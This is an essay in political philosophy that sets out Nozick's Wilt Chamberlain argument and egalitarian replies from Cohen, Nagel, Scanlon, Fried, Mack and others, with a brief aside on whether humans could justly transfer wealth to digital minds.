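# Egalitarian replies to the Wilt Chamberlain argument, and what they imply for transferring human wealth to digital minds

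## The Wilt Chamberlain argument step by step

The Wilt Chamberlain argument is a thought experiment in political philosophy about whether inequality can be unjust when it results from free exchange. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked readers to imagine that everyone starts with a just share of wealth and a million people then each pay a small sum to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up rich, and nobody has stolen or lied. Nozick concluded that the new, unequal distribution is just, and that justice therefore cannot consist in keeping people's wealth to a set pattern such as equality.

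Nozick (1938–2002) taught at Harvard, as did John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* had come out three years before *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Rawls held that the state may tax and redistribute to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Nozick defended a minimal state, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does nothing to move wealth from richer to poorer. Bader and Meadowcroft, in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick’s Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, report that philosophers almost universally reject his theory, including many who share his practical conclusions. Most writers on Nozick try instead to answer his objections to rival theories, above all the Chamberlain argument. Egalitarians, who think justice limits how unequal people's shares may become, have the most to answer.

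### Entitlement theory and its rivals

Nozick wrote about *holdings*, meaning what a person owns or controls, such as money, land, goods and claims on them. He distrusted the word "distribution" because it suggests that somebody is handing things out. He thought that nobody hands out wealth in a free society, just as nobody hands out spouses where people choose whom to marry. People got most of what they have from other people, as gifts or in exchange for something.

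Nozick's own view, the entitlement theory, has three principles. The principle of just acquisition covers how someone comes to own an unowned thing. It includes a condition, the Lockean proviso, that the acquisition must not worsen the position of those who can no longer use the thing. The principle of just transfer covers how a holding passes from one owner to another, by sale or gift but not by theft or fraud. The principle of rectification covers how to put right past breaches of the other two. In a world without such breaches, a person is entitled to a holding if and only if they acquired it justly or received it by just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. A distribution is just when everyone is entitled to what they hold, whatever its overall pattern.

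Nozick never stated the three principles in usable form. He called the truth about acquisition "complicated" and didn't spell it out, and he did the same with transfer. Eric Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, considers this a serious gap, since Nozick also relied on readers' intuitions instead of explaining why some ways of acquiring a thing give a person title to it and others do not. The gap seems harmless at first in the Chamberlain story, because buying a ticket is a very clear case of valid transfer.

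The entitlement theory is *historical*, meaning that whether a holding is just depends on how it came about. A *patterned* principle makes just shares vary with some feature of people. Nozick's example is distribution by moral merit, under which nobody may have a larger share than someone of greater merit. Suppose an aunt leaves her house to one of two sisters. On the entitlement theory, the house belongs to that sister if the aunt owned it and chose to leave it to her. The merit principle would settle the matter by which sister is the better person, regardless of the will. Nozick thought that almost every principle philosophers had proposed filled the blank in "to each according to his ___" with need, effort, usefulness or a weighted mixture. The entitlement theory does not fill it. People may earn wages, win bets, inherit or find things, and no single feature predicts their total holdings.

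Nozick first distinguished patterned principles from *end-result* principles, which judge a distribution only by who has how much. Strict equality is an end-result principle. He then extended "pattern" to include end-result principles, and the word has that wider sense here.

Mack argues against pure end-result principles with an example in which three people have incomes of 4, 22 and 13. Someone who wants the largest total will prefer this to 12, 10 and 9. But the person with 4 is the slave of the person with 22, and the person with 13 is the overseer. This plainly matters, yet the incomes alone don't show it. An egalitarian can easily concede the point by condemning slavery on other grounds and still holding that free people should have roughly equal shares. Nozick needed an argument that would work even against an egalitarian who conceded this.

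### A million quarters

Nozick begins by letting the reader choose whatever distribution they think is just, such as equal shares or shares based on need. He then supposes that society has achieved this distribution, which he calls D1.

Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each home ticket. Spectators drop this money into a separate box with his name on it, so they know where it is going. They could have spent it on candy bars or the movies instead. Over the season one million people come, and Chamberlain collects $250,000, more than anyone else has. The resulting distribution is D2. Is he entitled to the money? Is D2 unjust, and if so, why?

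The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* retells the argument with a society of one million and one people who start with equal shares. If each starts with $10,000 (an illustrative figure) and there are no other transactions, then after the season a million people have $9,999.75 each and Chamberlain has $260,000. Shares are no longer equal, although nobody else has lost enough to notice.

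Nozick expected the objection that his example presupposed a market economy, so he moved it to a socialist society, where Chamberlain does his assigned work and plays for extra money after hours. In another version, a citizen melts down some personal possessions, builds a machine from the metal, and offers others a weekly philosophy lecture in return for cranking its handle. Nozick argued that small factories would appear this way unless they were banned, so a socialist state would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

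### The premises

Nozick put most of the argument as a string of rhetorical questions. Written out as statements, it runs:

1. People are entitled to their shares under D1.
2. This entitlement includes the right to transfer those shares to others.
3. The spectators pay Chamberlain voluntarily.
4. Third parties, meaning people who took no part in the exchange, still have their own shares.
5. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

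Therefore D2 is just.

*Justice*, an MIT teaching handout by Sophie Horowitz (2012), sets out the refutation of patterns in two steps. First, D2 is just because it came from D1 by permissible transfers. Second, D2 differs from D1, so D1 was not the only just distribution. Anyone who held that a distribution is just *only if* it fits the favoured pattern now faces a counterexample that starts from the distribution they favoured. Since the reader chose the pattern, the same argument can be repeated against other patterns.

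Mack seems right to read Nozick's argument as an objection from within patterned theories. A defender of such a theory has declared that the spectators' shares are theirs as a matter of justice. Condemning the result when the spectators do something harmless with those shares looks like taking the declaration back. Mack quotes the philosopher Hillel Steiner's summary, that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created". It would therefore be a mistake to read Nozick as simply saying that liberty matters more than equality, a claim an egalitarian could dismiss.

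Premise 1 is the opponent's own view, so rejecting it means giving up the pattern they started with. Premise 3 is stipulated in the story. Nozick defended premise 2 in one line, by asking what the shares were for "if not to do something with". He defended premise 4 at greater length. Before the payments, he said, nobody outside the exchange had any claim of justice on the spectators' quarters, and he asked how handing the quarters to Chamberlain could give an outsider such a claim. This is a good question, and an egalitarian does not answer it by merely repeating that D2 fails to fit the pattern.

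Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, credits Steiner with observing that the argument counts only against applying a pattern repeatedly. It is therefore no objection to dividing the land equally once and then letting people trade as they please.

### Just steps and valid inference

The argument depends most on premise 5, the preservation principle, which Nozick explained by comparing it with logic. If all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air. Valid rules of inference like this one preserve truth, however many times they are applied. Nozick held that just transfers preserve justice in the same way. On this view, if D2 contains an injustice, then either D1 already contained it or somebody's payment introduced it, and he challenged egalitarians to show where it arose.

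Nozick also noted a difference between logic and holdings. A conclusion is true if it could have been validly derived from true premises, but a holding is just only if it actually came about through just steps. A thief has no right to stolen goods, even though the victims could have given them as presents.

A second difference, which Nozick did not discuss, does more damage to his argument. Logicians can prove that a rule of inference preserves truth because they have an account of truth to check the rule against. Proving that a kind of transfer preserves justice would likewise require an account of justice that does not already assume the answer, and the two sides disagree about what justice is. So the comparison clarifies what the preservation principle means but gives little reason to believe it.

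"Just steps" can be read in two ways. It could mean steps in which nobody does anything wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen read it this way and gave a counterexample, which Mack discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone's rolling pin rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen, and the neighbour innocently mistakes it for one they lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the pin still belongs to its first owner. Mack replies that Nozick meant only steps that transfer title, and that transferring title requires an informed and voluntary dealing between the parties.

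The narrower reading deals with the rolling pin example. But if a just step is by definition one that transfers a valid title, it is unsurprising that just steps lead to just holdings. The question is then whether a million ticket payments, with all their effects, amount to steps of that kind. Nozick thought it obvious that they do. The missing principle of transfer matters here because we would have expected it to explain why.

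### Continual interference

Nozick's second conclusion from the story is that no one can keep a society to a pattern without continually interfering in people's lives. Readers often conflate it with the first.

Suppose that the state taxes away 70 per cent of Chamberlain's $250,000 and shares the money out among the spectators. He keeps $75,000, and each of them gets back 17.5 cents. The resulting distribution, D3, is closer to equality than D2. Next season the spectators buy tickets again. The state must either stop them or take the money back again, and must keep doing so for as long as it wants to maintain the pattern. Gifts also disturb the pattern, as when parents help a grown child. Nozick reasonably thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to preserve the pattern voluntarily, since they would all have to want it above other things, know which of their own actions would upset it, and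 coordinate with strangers.

The first conclusion concerns whether D2 is just, and the second concerns what it would take to prevent or undo D2. An egalitarian can reject the first and accept the second, because keeping wealth roughly equal does take regular taxation, which is what egalitarians propose. Julian Sanchez, setting out on his blog what a fair critic could say against Nozick, pointed out that the claim about interference has little force without the claim that just steps preserve justice. He is right, because the objection to interference assumes that Chamberlain has a right to the money the tax takes. If he has no such right, collecting it every year is no more objectionable than catching burglars every year.

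It also matters how the state interferes. Daniel Weltman, in *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism*, describes the reply that a government could aim at rough equality over whole lifetimes, taxing Chamberlain a little extra each year rather than taking his earnings as soon as the game ends. Rawls similarly said that under his principles people know in advance what tax they will owe on the money they earn, so the state seizes nothing without warning. Mack answers for Nozick that tastes, skills and technology change unpredictably, so a state that keeps aiming at the same pattern of distribution must keep changing its rules, and Rawls admitted that adjustments are always necessary. That is true, but legislatures also revise contract and property law, and few people call that continual interference. Announcing the tax in advance does not make it voluntary, but it does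 make the image of officials constantly intervening in people's exchanges seem exaggerated.

Nozick claimed further support from a result by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose there are four possible states of society, W, X, Y and Z. Ann has the right to decide between X and Y, and Bob has the right to decide between Z and W. From best to worst, Ann ranks the states W, X, Y, Z, and Bob ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so a ranking for society as a whole should do the same. Ann uses her right to put X above Y, and Bob uses his to put Z above W. No ranking can meet all these conditions, because W would have to be above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W.

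Nozick replied to Sen's result by treating rights as limits on the options society can choose from, rather than as votes on how to rank them. People first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. Any legitimate pattern must be among those options. But Nozick made this conditional on entitlements to holdings being rights to dispose of them, which is premise 2. An egalitarian who thinks that shares come with a narrower right can accept both Sen's result and Nozick's reply, and still support taxing Chamberlain.

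(Nozick had yet another argument against redistribution, that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor" because it gives other people partial ownership of the worker. It rests on ideas about who owns a person's actions, and it stands or falls separately from the Chamberlain story.)

### Patterns that survive

Nozick admitted that his claim that liberty upsets patterns was a bit too strong, since some very weak patterns might survive free exchange. He considered the principle that a distribution should be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Free exchange tends towards such a distribution because people trade when both sides gain. But he noted that if a person receives a gift that they could profitably swap with someone else, the distribution falls short of the standard until they do. New possibilities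 can also upset a Pareto-optimal distribution, as when Chamberlain grows up and starts playing basketball.

Nozick was confident that voluntary actions can overturn any pattern with an egalitarian component, and any pattern substantial enough for someone to have proposed it as the core of distributive justice. He would have liked to prove a theorem to this effect, but he offered only a conjecture that every pattern is either unstable or one that the entitlement system already satisfies. In a footnote, he left open the possibility that an undirected, self-correcting process could return a society to its pattern after each disturbance, and said that someone should investigate this.

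The conjecture is plausible, but Nozick's definition of "unstable" covers both patterns that break easily and patterns that rarely break. The first ticket sale breaks strict equality. A principle that only requires that nobody fall below some minimum survives the whole basketball season, since losing 25 cents ruins no spectator, and is violated only when somebody gambles or gives away nearly everything. Maintaining strict equality therefore takes far more interference than maintaining a minimum, and many egalitarians want something closer to the minimum.

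### Where the replies attack

Because the argument looks valid, critics of its conclusion have to reject a premise. Hardly any reject the first, so their replies concentrate on the other four.

One reply is that a share can be justly mine without my having an unlimited right to pass it on, or the recipient an unlimited right to keep it. Another questions how much the spectators chose voluntarily, since agreeing to part with 25 cents does not necessarily mean agreeing to live alongside a man with $250,000. Cohen's *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, is the classic source for much of the egalitarian case, including the objection that third parties do not keep what they had, because what a person can do with a fixed sum depends on how much others hold. Nozick conceded in a footnote that a transfer can change an outsider's options. Rawls's reply, which bears on the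 preservation principle, is that a long run of fair exchanges can concentrate power until later exchanges are no longer fair, so institutions must correct for this as it happens. Nozick allowed that what he said might be acceptable within a theory that includes such institutions, "if kept in its proper place".

The remaining reply challenges the appeal to liberty behind the complaint about interference. Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, notes that enforcing property rights also restricts people by keeping non-owners away from what others own. If so, both positions involve interference, and the Chamberlain story alone cannot show which interference is justified.

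The dispute would extend to digital minds if they existed, meaning minds that run on computers and whose interests, if they have any, matter for their own sake. On Nozick's view, humans who justly held their wealth could transfer it to such minds one voluntary payment at a time, and other humans whose holdings stayed intact would have no grounds to call this unjust. On some patterned views, digital minds could have a claim on human wealth that no human had agreed to, and the claim could be very large if they got far more well-being from each dollar than humans do.

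## Whether just starting shares carry an unlimited right to transfer and to keep

Nozick lets readers choose how much each person has in D1, but not what rights come with it. A share of $10,000 could be money that its owner may spend, lend, give away or burn, with every recipient free to keep all of it. It could also be money that its owner may spend as they please, under a rule that a fifth of whatever anyone earns goes to the state. If everyone starts with $10,000, the distribution is equal under either set of terms, but only the first guarantees that Chamberlain can keep his full $250,000.

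Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights, such as the rights to use a thing, keep others off it, rent it out, sell it, and leave it to one's children. People regularly hold some of these rights without the rest, as when a tenant can live in a flat but can't sell it. Egalitarians therefore charge that premise 2 assumes what Nozick set out to prove. If people in D1 owned their shares absolutely, nobody could later tax those shares to restore a pattern, so someone who favours a pattern has no reason to grant absolute ownership.

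### Nagel's version and Scanlon's

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made this charge in "Libertarianism without Foundations", his 1975 review of Nozick's book. He thought Nozick had misread his opponents by treating their patterned principles as principles for distributing absolute entitlements. He also complained, more broadly, that Nozick never argued for the strong rights on which the rest of his theory depends. Nagel did not reject rights as such, and in a later foreword to Nozick's book he wrote that liberals do recognise inviolable rights, but not "an unlimited natural right to acquire and dispose of private property".

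In "Nozick on Rights, Liberty, and Property" (1976), Thomas Scanlon proposed settling which rights come with ownership by considering how much control over their own life a right gives its holder and how much it burdens everyone else. Nozick's examples show that control matters, since most people would hate to need permission for every purchase. But the examples do not show that control matters so much that no burden on others could justify limiting it.

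Nozick would have to answer the two versions differently. He could answer Nagel by supplying the missing foundation, and Mark Friedman, in Natural Rights Libertarian's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, believes Nozick did. On Friedman's reading, competent adults are rational agents, and forcing them to do things, including handing over justly acquired property, is the wrong way to treat a rational agent. That foundation would not answer Scanlon, who can agree that rational agents deserve control over their lives and still ask how much. It may not answer Nagel either, because a tax forces people to hand over their own property only if the whole pre-tax sum was theirs, which is the point in dispute.

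An article from the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, considers the objection that people who dislike an egalitarian society's terms could leave and take their property with them. It concedes that this objection fails against Nagel, because he denies that people have property rights independent of society. On his view, the emigrants would first have to establish which property is theirs.

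Nozick came close to conceding the main point himself. In a passage that Mack quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that patterned principles "do not give people what entitlement principles do, only better distributed". He added, as a criticism, that they leave out a right to decide how to use one's own holdings. But his argument was supposed to work from the opponent's own commitments. If he is right that patterned shares come with narrower rights, he cannot also say that a defender of patterns has already granted premise 2 in its unlimited form.

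The charge does not show that the narrower rights are correct. An egalitarian who writes a tax into D1 and then says that the tax wrongs nobody also begs the question. The charge shows only that the Chamberlain story cannot be used to choose between the two accounts of ownership, because each account implies a different conclusion about the story.

Many libertarians also reject premise 2 in its unlimited form. Fried (2011), in *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, notes that most libertarians who accept a state also accept compulsory taxes for public goods, and that Nozick was unusual among prominent libertarians in denying that society owes anything to its worst-off members. Most would guarantee a basic minimum to people who cannot provide it for themselves. Someone who accepts a tax for that purpose thinks a person can justly own money and still owe part of it.

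### A ticket with a known tax

Suppose everyone knows before the season opens that the state takes 20 per cent of all earnings. A million spectators each drop 25 cents into Chamberlain's box. He collects $250,000, pays $50,000 in tax and keeps $200,000. Nobody forced the spectators to come or misled them about where the money would go, so their payments are as voluntary as in Nozick's version.

It is hard to say what the spectators have lost. Each paid the same quarter and saw the same game, so those who came for the basketball have no complaint about what they got. But a fan who wanted Chamberlain to end up a full quarter richer can complain that this now takes 31.25 cents. The fan can still make him that much richer, but it costs 25 per cent more.

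The spectators could lose in another way. Chamberlain might insist on taking home $250,000 as before, so that they pay an extra 6.25 cents a ticket, or he might decide that $200,000 isn't enough and not play. At a tax rate of 100 per cent he would have no financial reason to play the extra games, so the spectators would be legally free to pay him but would have nothing to buy. The example therefore works for moderate taxes but gets worse as the rate rises, and it doesn't help someone who wants to restore exact equality after every game.

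According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a patterned principle need not ban "capitalist acts" between adults, since "it just raises their taxes". On this reading, Nozick refuted only an egalitarianism that stops people from buying tickets, which nobody has reason to hold. But Mack says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nozick never accused his opponents of forbidding the payments. Nozick's accusation, as described earlier, is that they take back what they have assigned.

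Mack is probably right about what Nozick meant, but the taxed ticket still answers the accusation if the tax was part of the assignment. On Rawls's view, as Mack himself describes it, justice assigns Chamberlain whatever income he ends up with over his life under a public set of rules that includes the taxes, not a sum of money on the day before the season. So the state withdraws nothing when it collects the $50,000, because he never held that money free of tax.

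Nozick asked what people's shares were for, "if not to do something with". Spectators can still spend, save, lend or give away a taxed share, and being able to do something with it does not imply being able to do everything with it. Nozick's retort does work against an egalitarian who would allow no transfers at all. Horowitz mentions a similar view, which comes from Cohen, that if people own everything jointly, nobody has exclusive rights over anything and everyone has some say in what the others do. Nozick's rule of just transfer would then never apply. Few people would want to live where a million co-owners had to approve each ticket, and the quarters would be of little use to those who held them.

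A better libertarian answer is that spending expresses what people value. Essential Scholars (2023), which publishes introductions to classical liberal thinkers, takes the Chamberlain argument to imply that the line between civil and economic rights is arbitrary. Friedman similarly asks Nagel why the state may coerce people into supporting a welfare state when they would rather use their money for something else, if it may not coerce them out of holding offensive opinions. Rawls did draw such a line. His list of basic liberties, which Fried quotes, includes the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience and the right to hold personal property, but not the freedom to employ people, invest or accumulate wealth. The libertarian philosopher Loren Lomasky objected that amassing a fortune is a project in life like any other, and that Rawls had no neutral reason to rank political participation above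 it.

This argument has some force. A law that banned paying basketball players because legislators thought basketball vulgar would be objectionable for much the same reasons as censorship. A 20 per cent tax on all earnings is less like censorship, since it applies to basketball players and opera singers alike, whatever legislators think of their fans' taste. The tax does leave less money for everyone's projects, but whether that wrongs anyone depends once more on whose money it was. The value of self-expression doesn't settle that question, because people can express their values only with what belongs to them.

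### The right to give and the right to keep

Premise 2 is about what spectators may do with their quarters, but the conclusion is about a different right, Chamberlain's right to keep what he receives. I may be free to give my money to anyone I like, but a judge hearing my case may still have no right to accept it. Parents can be free to name their heirs in a will even if those heirs must pay inheritance tax. Likewise, the state can tax Chamberlain on what he receives without changing the spectators' right to give.

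Nozick would call this one-sided. He complained that writers on justice discuss whether people have a right to inherit but overlook whether they have a right to bequeath. He has a point at high tax rates, because a gift that the recipient must surrender is hardly a gift, but at 20 per cent the recipient keeps most of it.

Barbara Fried's *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited* (1995) uses libertarian premises to examine who is entitled to the surplus value that things fetch on the market. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose account of property Nozick adapted, held that people come to own things by working on them. Fried accepts for argument's sake that people own the things they have worked for or bought. She denies that they also own the surplus value, because it comes from scarcity rather than the owner's labour.

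Suppose Chamberlain's next-best job would pay $50,000, so he would play the season for anything above that. Economists call the other $200,000 of his $250,000 a rent, meaning a payment beyond what it takes to get someone to do the work. He earns it because hardly anyone else can play as he does. If ten equally good players moved to town, the team could hire any of them and his pay would fall towards $50,000, even if he trained as hard and played as well as before. His labour therefore cannot explain the $200,000. Nor would a tax on the rent stop him playing, as long as it left him more than the other job would.

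Fried thought Nozick had picked an unusually appealing rich man, and she offered a less appealing one. In her version, Chamberlain buys land in Manhattan for $10,000, and its value rises to $250,000 for reasons he had nothing to do with. He is now just as rich as the basketball player. Many readers who would let the player keep his money feel less sure about the landowner, yet all the landowner's dealings were voluntary too.

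The libertarian economists Ivan Jankovic and Walter Block, in *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (*Journal of Libertarian Studies*, 2022), reject the land example, saying that it relies on the labour theory of value, the discredited view that goods get their worth from the work put into them. That seems wrong. Fried can agree that prices depend on supply and demand, and her argument needs them to, since it is about the gap between the price and anything the owner did. Their stronger objection is that Chamberlain risked his $10,000. If taxpayers share his gain, they ask, must taxpayers also compensate him when a $250,000 house loses 80 per cent of its value because crime has risen nearby? A consistent egalitarian should probably say yes to some extent, and tax systems that let people set losses against gains already do this in part.

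*"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited* (2015), a direct reply to Fried in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, argues that her conclusion does not follow from the Lockean and Nozickian principles she accepts. There is good reason to think so. Nozick said Chamberlain was entitled to the money because the spectators owned it and gave it to him, not because he worked for it, so a lottery winner or an heir is just as entitled as a hard worker. Showing that labour did not create the surplus therefore weakens Locke's account of how people first come to own things more than it weakens Nozick's account of transfer. For her argument to apply to Chamberlain's $200,000, Fried also has to deny that spectators can pass on a complete, untaxed title to their quarters, which is the original dispute over premise 2. She contributes to that dispute by removing one reason people side with Nozick, the feeling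 that Chamberlain's work has made all of the money his.

### Roads, schools and unearned talent

In a passage that Jankovic and Block quote, Fried wrote that Chamberlain "has no right to keep it all" because he did not earn his talents and can exploit them only thanks to the society he lives in. These two arguments often appear together in politics, but it is better to consider them separately.

The argument from society is the one Senator Elizabeth Warren made about factory owners, who moved their goods on roads and hired workers whom "the rest of us paid to educate". Chamberlain likewise needed schools, roads, an arena and police. He therefore owes something back. Jankovic and Block raise a string of difficulties:

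- Everyone uses the roads. The spectators drove to the game on them. If Chamberlain pays extra, he is paying for having used the same roads to better effect, which makes the charge a tax on ability.
- The rich already pay more. Drawing on a 2009 paper from the Tax Policy Center, they report that the top 1 per cent of American earners received 16 per cent of income and paid 23 per cent of federal taxes.
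- It is often unclear who the debtor is. When a lorry carries goods to a Walmart, the driver, the suppliers, the shareholders and the customers all gain from the road.
- People who receive a benefit they never agreed to pay for do not owe anything for it.

The last of these would rule out nearly all taxation, including the taxes that pay for police in most versions of a minimal state. The others are fairly damaging to the idea that Chamberlain owes a debt. A debt has a creditor and an amount, so he could settle his with a toll. His use of a road is no reason for the money to go to the poor rather than to the road-builders.

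An egalitarian can make better use of the same facts by dropping the talk of debt. Chamberlain could not sell his jump shot if he were alone on an island. The $250,000 exists because of his skill together with a league, a city and a million people with money to spare, so it is far from obvious that he has a claim to all of it before there are any rules about who gets what. The same is true of the spectators' wages, and the 20 per cent tax applies to those too. Chamberlain is therefore not the only one who pays under a general income tax, which answers Jankovic and Block's question of why he alone should pay for an exchange that the spectators took part in.

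The argument from talent comes from Rawls, who held that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of native endowments". Chamberlain did nothing to deserve his height. Rawls thought that even the character that makes people practise hard depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. Nozick and Lomasky replied, as Fried explains, that this argument confuses deserving one's talents with being entitled to keep them and decide how to use them. Their reply is convincing as far as it goes. Nobody deserves to have been born with two healthy kidneys, but it doesn't follow that the state may take one for a patient who has none.

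But a tax on earnings leaves Chamberlain his height and his choice of whether to play. Nozick's conclusion requires that Chamberlain be entitled both to his talent and to the full price that other people will pay for its use. The kidney example supports his entitlement to the talent but gives little support for his entitlement to the full price.

Jankovic and Block raise two further objections. The first is that Rawls must accept a tax on height, since height is as undeserved as any other advantage. They draw on the economists Greg Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl, who calculated that a standard utilitarian tax system would charge Americans over six feet tall who earn $50,000 about $4,500 a year more, because tall people tend to earn more than short ones. Mankiw and Weinzierl meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Jankovic and Block think it applies to Rawls too. Their second objection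 is that redistribution could never remove luck from people's shares. A family that can afford only a mediocre state university has been unlucky compared with one that can afford Harvard, just as a poor family has been unlucky compared with both.

Jankovic and Block are right that no tax removes luck, but Rawls could answer that he wasn't trying to remove it. He wanted rules under which the lucky gain only in ways that also benefit the unlucky, and an income tax can aim at that without anyone measuring natural advantages such as height. Jankovic and Block say they are arguing only against the claim that redistribution abolishes arbitrariness, not against Rawls's principle in general.

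Their most important objection applies to the arguments about society and about talent. Even if Chamberlain isn't entitled to the surplus, it doesn't follow that anyone else is, since the poor didn't earn it either. If the only complaint is that the money is undeserved, they suggest, the state might as well make Chamberlain burn it.

This does refute the short argument from "he doesn't deserve it" to "they do". But the law still needs some rule for things to which no one has a prior claim, such as the house of someone who dies without heirs or a will. Equal division and priority to the needy are reasonable candidates. Philosophers known as left-libertarians defend a rule of this type. They hold that people own themselves but share the value of what nobody made. Fried describes a range of their proposals, from taxing land rents and dividing the proceeds equally to treating language, knowledge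 and working markets as common property. Hillel Steiner even included the human gene pool, which would make Chamberlain's height partly a common asset. Even without Steiner's view, "nobody deserves it" doesn't settle whether Chamberlain or the spectators should have it.

### Whether egalitarians promise more than they can deliver

Mack defends premise 2 differently, without relying on who made the surplus. He argues that telling people a share is justly theirs means telling them they can count on it, which a defender of a pattern cannot honestly do. The state must keep changing its rules to maintain a pattern, so income that counts as just this year may count as unjust next year. This leaves people, in Mack's phrase, "in the dark about what our just income claims really are". *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers 2017) calls this the false-promise argument and quotes Mack's 2002 statement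 of it at length.

The trouble arises even where nobody trades. Suppose two neighbours start with 100 sacks of grain each, and one eats 60 while the other eats none. Equality now requires the second neighbour to give the first 30 sacks, despite having done nothing but store the grain. It is then unclear in what sense the second neighbour ever owned the 100 sacks.

Strict equality of holdings has no good answer to this objection, but other egalitarian views do. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, many egalitarians now want shares to reflect people's choices while correcting for their luck, so they would let the thrifty neighbour keep the grain. Cohen credited Dworkin with taking over the most powerful idea of the anti-egalitarian right, choice and responsibility. Dworkin's approach answers the objection for savers, but not for someone whose income comes from scarce talent, since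 that is partly luck. Mack's worry about changing rules therefore still applies to Chamberlain.

Barnes (2016), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux?*, replied that Mack's demand is either too strong or too weak. If people must know exactly what their future holdings will be worth, no theory can meet the demand, because nobody can predict market prices. Chamberlain's income, for example, would collapse if fans took up hockey. If a general description is enough, both sides can meet it. A libertarian can say that you will have whatever others freely pay you, and an egalitarian can say that you will have whatever you are left with under the rules that best fit the pattern. Barnes saw no reasonable demand in between that only the libertarian could meet. Barnes also answered Mack's demand to know how injustice got into D2, which raises separate questions about the combined effects of many exchanges.

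Rodgers and Rodgers think that just starting shares do carry an unlimited right to transfer and to keep. On the entitlement theory, what you justly hold remains yours until you do something to change that, whatever other people do. The theory guarantees your title to a holding but not its price, so your house is still yours if it loses half its value. Under a patterned principle, you can lose the title itself because your neighbours spent too much or a stranger invented something. Rodgers and Rodgers conclude that a good theory of justice must guarantee title, so patterned theories are not good theories.

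This answers Barnes, who considered only how precisely people can predict their holdings and overlooked the difference between losing value and losing title. It is less successful against egalitarians in general. The known tax falls on Chamberlain's earnings as they come in, and the state can still treat the $200,000 that remains as his for good. Rodgers and Rodgers say a patterned theorist can't promise this unless income after tax happens to match the pattern. That's true if the pattern is exact equality. But if the principle requires only that nobody fall below a minimum, he can keep the $200,000 indefinitely, as long as taxes on new earnings are enough to maintain the minimum. In an emergency they might not be, and then the guarantee would fail.

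The libertarian guarantee also has conditions. One is the Lockean proviso, which Rodgers and Rodgers say lets owners keep their property and limits only how they use it, in rare cases. In Nozick's version, as Mack explains, owners must pay compensation if their acquisitions leave others worse off on balance, so changes in other people's circumstances could make an owner poorer. Another condition is that the title was just to begin with. If it was not, Nozick's principle of rectification applies, and Fried observes that in the actual world this could have radical consequences, beginning with the return of America to its first inhabitants. A homeowner in Ohio would need to trace the land back through two centuries of sales and seizures to know whether the house is truly theirs, but can look up the rate of an ordinary income tax.

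Rodgers and Rodgers also say that people in rich countries can plan their lives because their governments do not try to preserve patterns of distribution. This is a fair observation, but it helps the moderate egalitarian at least as much as the libertarian. These countries tax high earners to support the poor, and people there can still make long-term plans, such as taking out thirty-year mortgages.

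### What it costs to accept D3

Another argument from Rodgers and Rodgers applies directly to the taxed ticket. Suppose an egalitarian says that D2 is unjust and that D3, in which Chamberlain has paid his tax, is just. D1 was also just, since the egalitarian picked it. Because D1 and D3 differ, the egalitarian can no longer claim that the same principles justify only one distribution. The only way to avoid this is to take back everything Chamberlain gained and return to D1.

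Suppose, as before, that Chamberlain and a million spectators start with $10,000 each, and that the state divides the $50,000 of tax equally among the spectators. Each spectator gets 5 cents back and ends up with $9,999.80, while Chamberlain ends up with $210,000. Anyone who calls this outcome just cannot also say that only equal shares are just. A strict egalitarian must therefore either abandon strict equality or defend taking the full $250,000 and accept that Chamberlain will probably stop playing.

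Most egalitarians lose less, since many never believed in a unique just distribution. Horowitz gives examples of principles that call for redistribution only when something specific goes wrong, such as people starving, a monopoly forming or one racial group becoming much poorer than the rest. A great many distributions satisfy all of these principles. Rawls's principles apply to a society's basic rules, and different choices by citizens under the same rules will produce different shares. Accepting D3 also doesn't mean accepting D2. A person can think that several distributions are just and that this one isn't, just as a speed limit permits many speeds and still forbids some.

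Even so, an egalitarian who makes this concession can no longer judge a distribution by its shape alone, and Nozick wanted at least that much. If Chamberlain had stolen $200,000 from the box, the final holdings could look exactly like D3, and no egalitarian would call them just. D3 is acceptable partly because of its history, in which the spectators chose to pay and Chamberlain paid the tax that everyone knew about. The egalitarian also has to say why the tax should be 20 per cent rather than 5 or 70. Since a 20 per cent tax doesn't restore the pattern, the reason has to come from what a $200,000 fortune does to other people that a smaller one would not, or from what the $50,000 does for those who receive it.

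## Why consent to each payment is not consent to the result

Nozick's spectators know that their quarters are going to Chamberlain, but Cohen thought Nozick took it for granted that anyone willing to pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain is also willing for him to have it. A fan might be glad that a million people can see him play for a quarter each, but sorry that he ends up with $250,000. Buying a ticket shows only that the game is worth 25 cents to the buyer. Premise 3, that the spectators pay voluntarily, can therefore be true of every payment even if the fans never agreed to D2.

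Cohen worried mainly about the power Chamberlain would gain from his fortune. He thought one reason to limit what a person holds, however they acquired it, is to stop them from gaining too much power over everyone else. He granted that people in market societies rarely care who gets the money they spend, but he thought this indifference was irrational and that Nozick's example relies on our being used to it.

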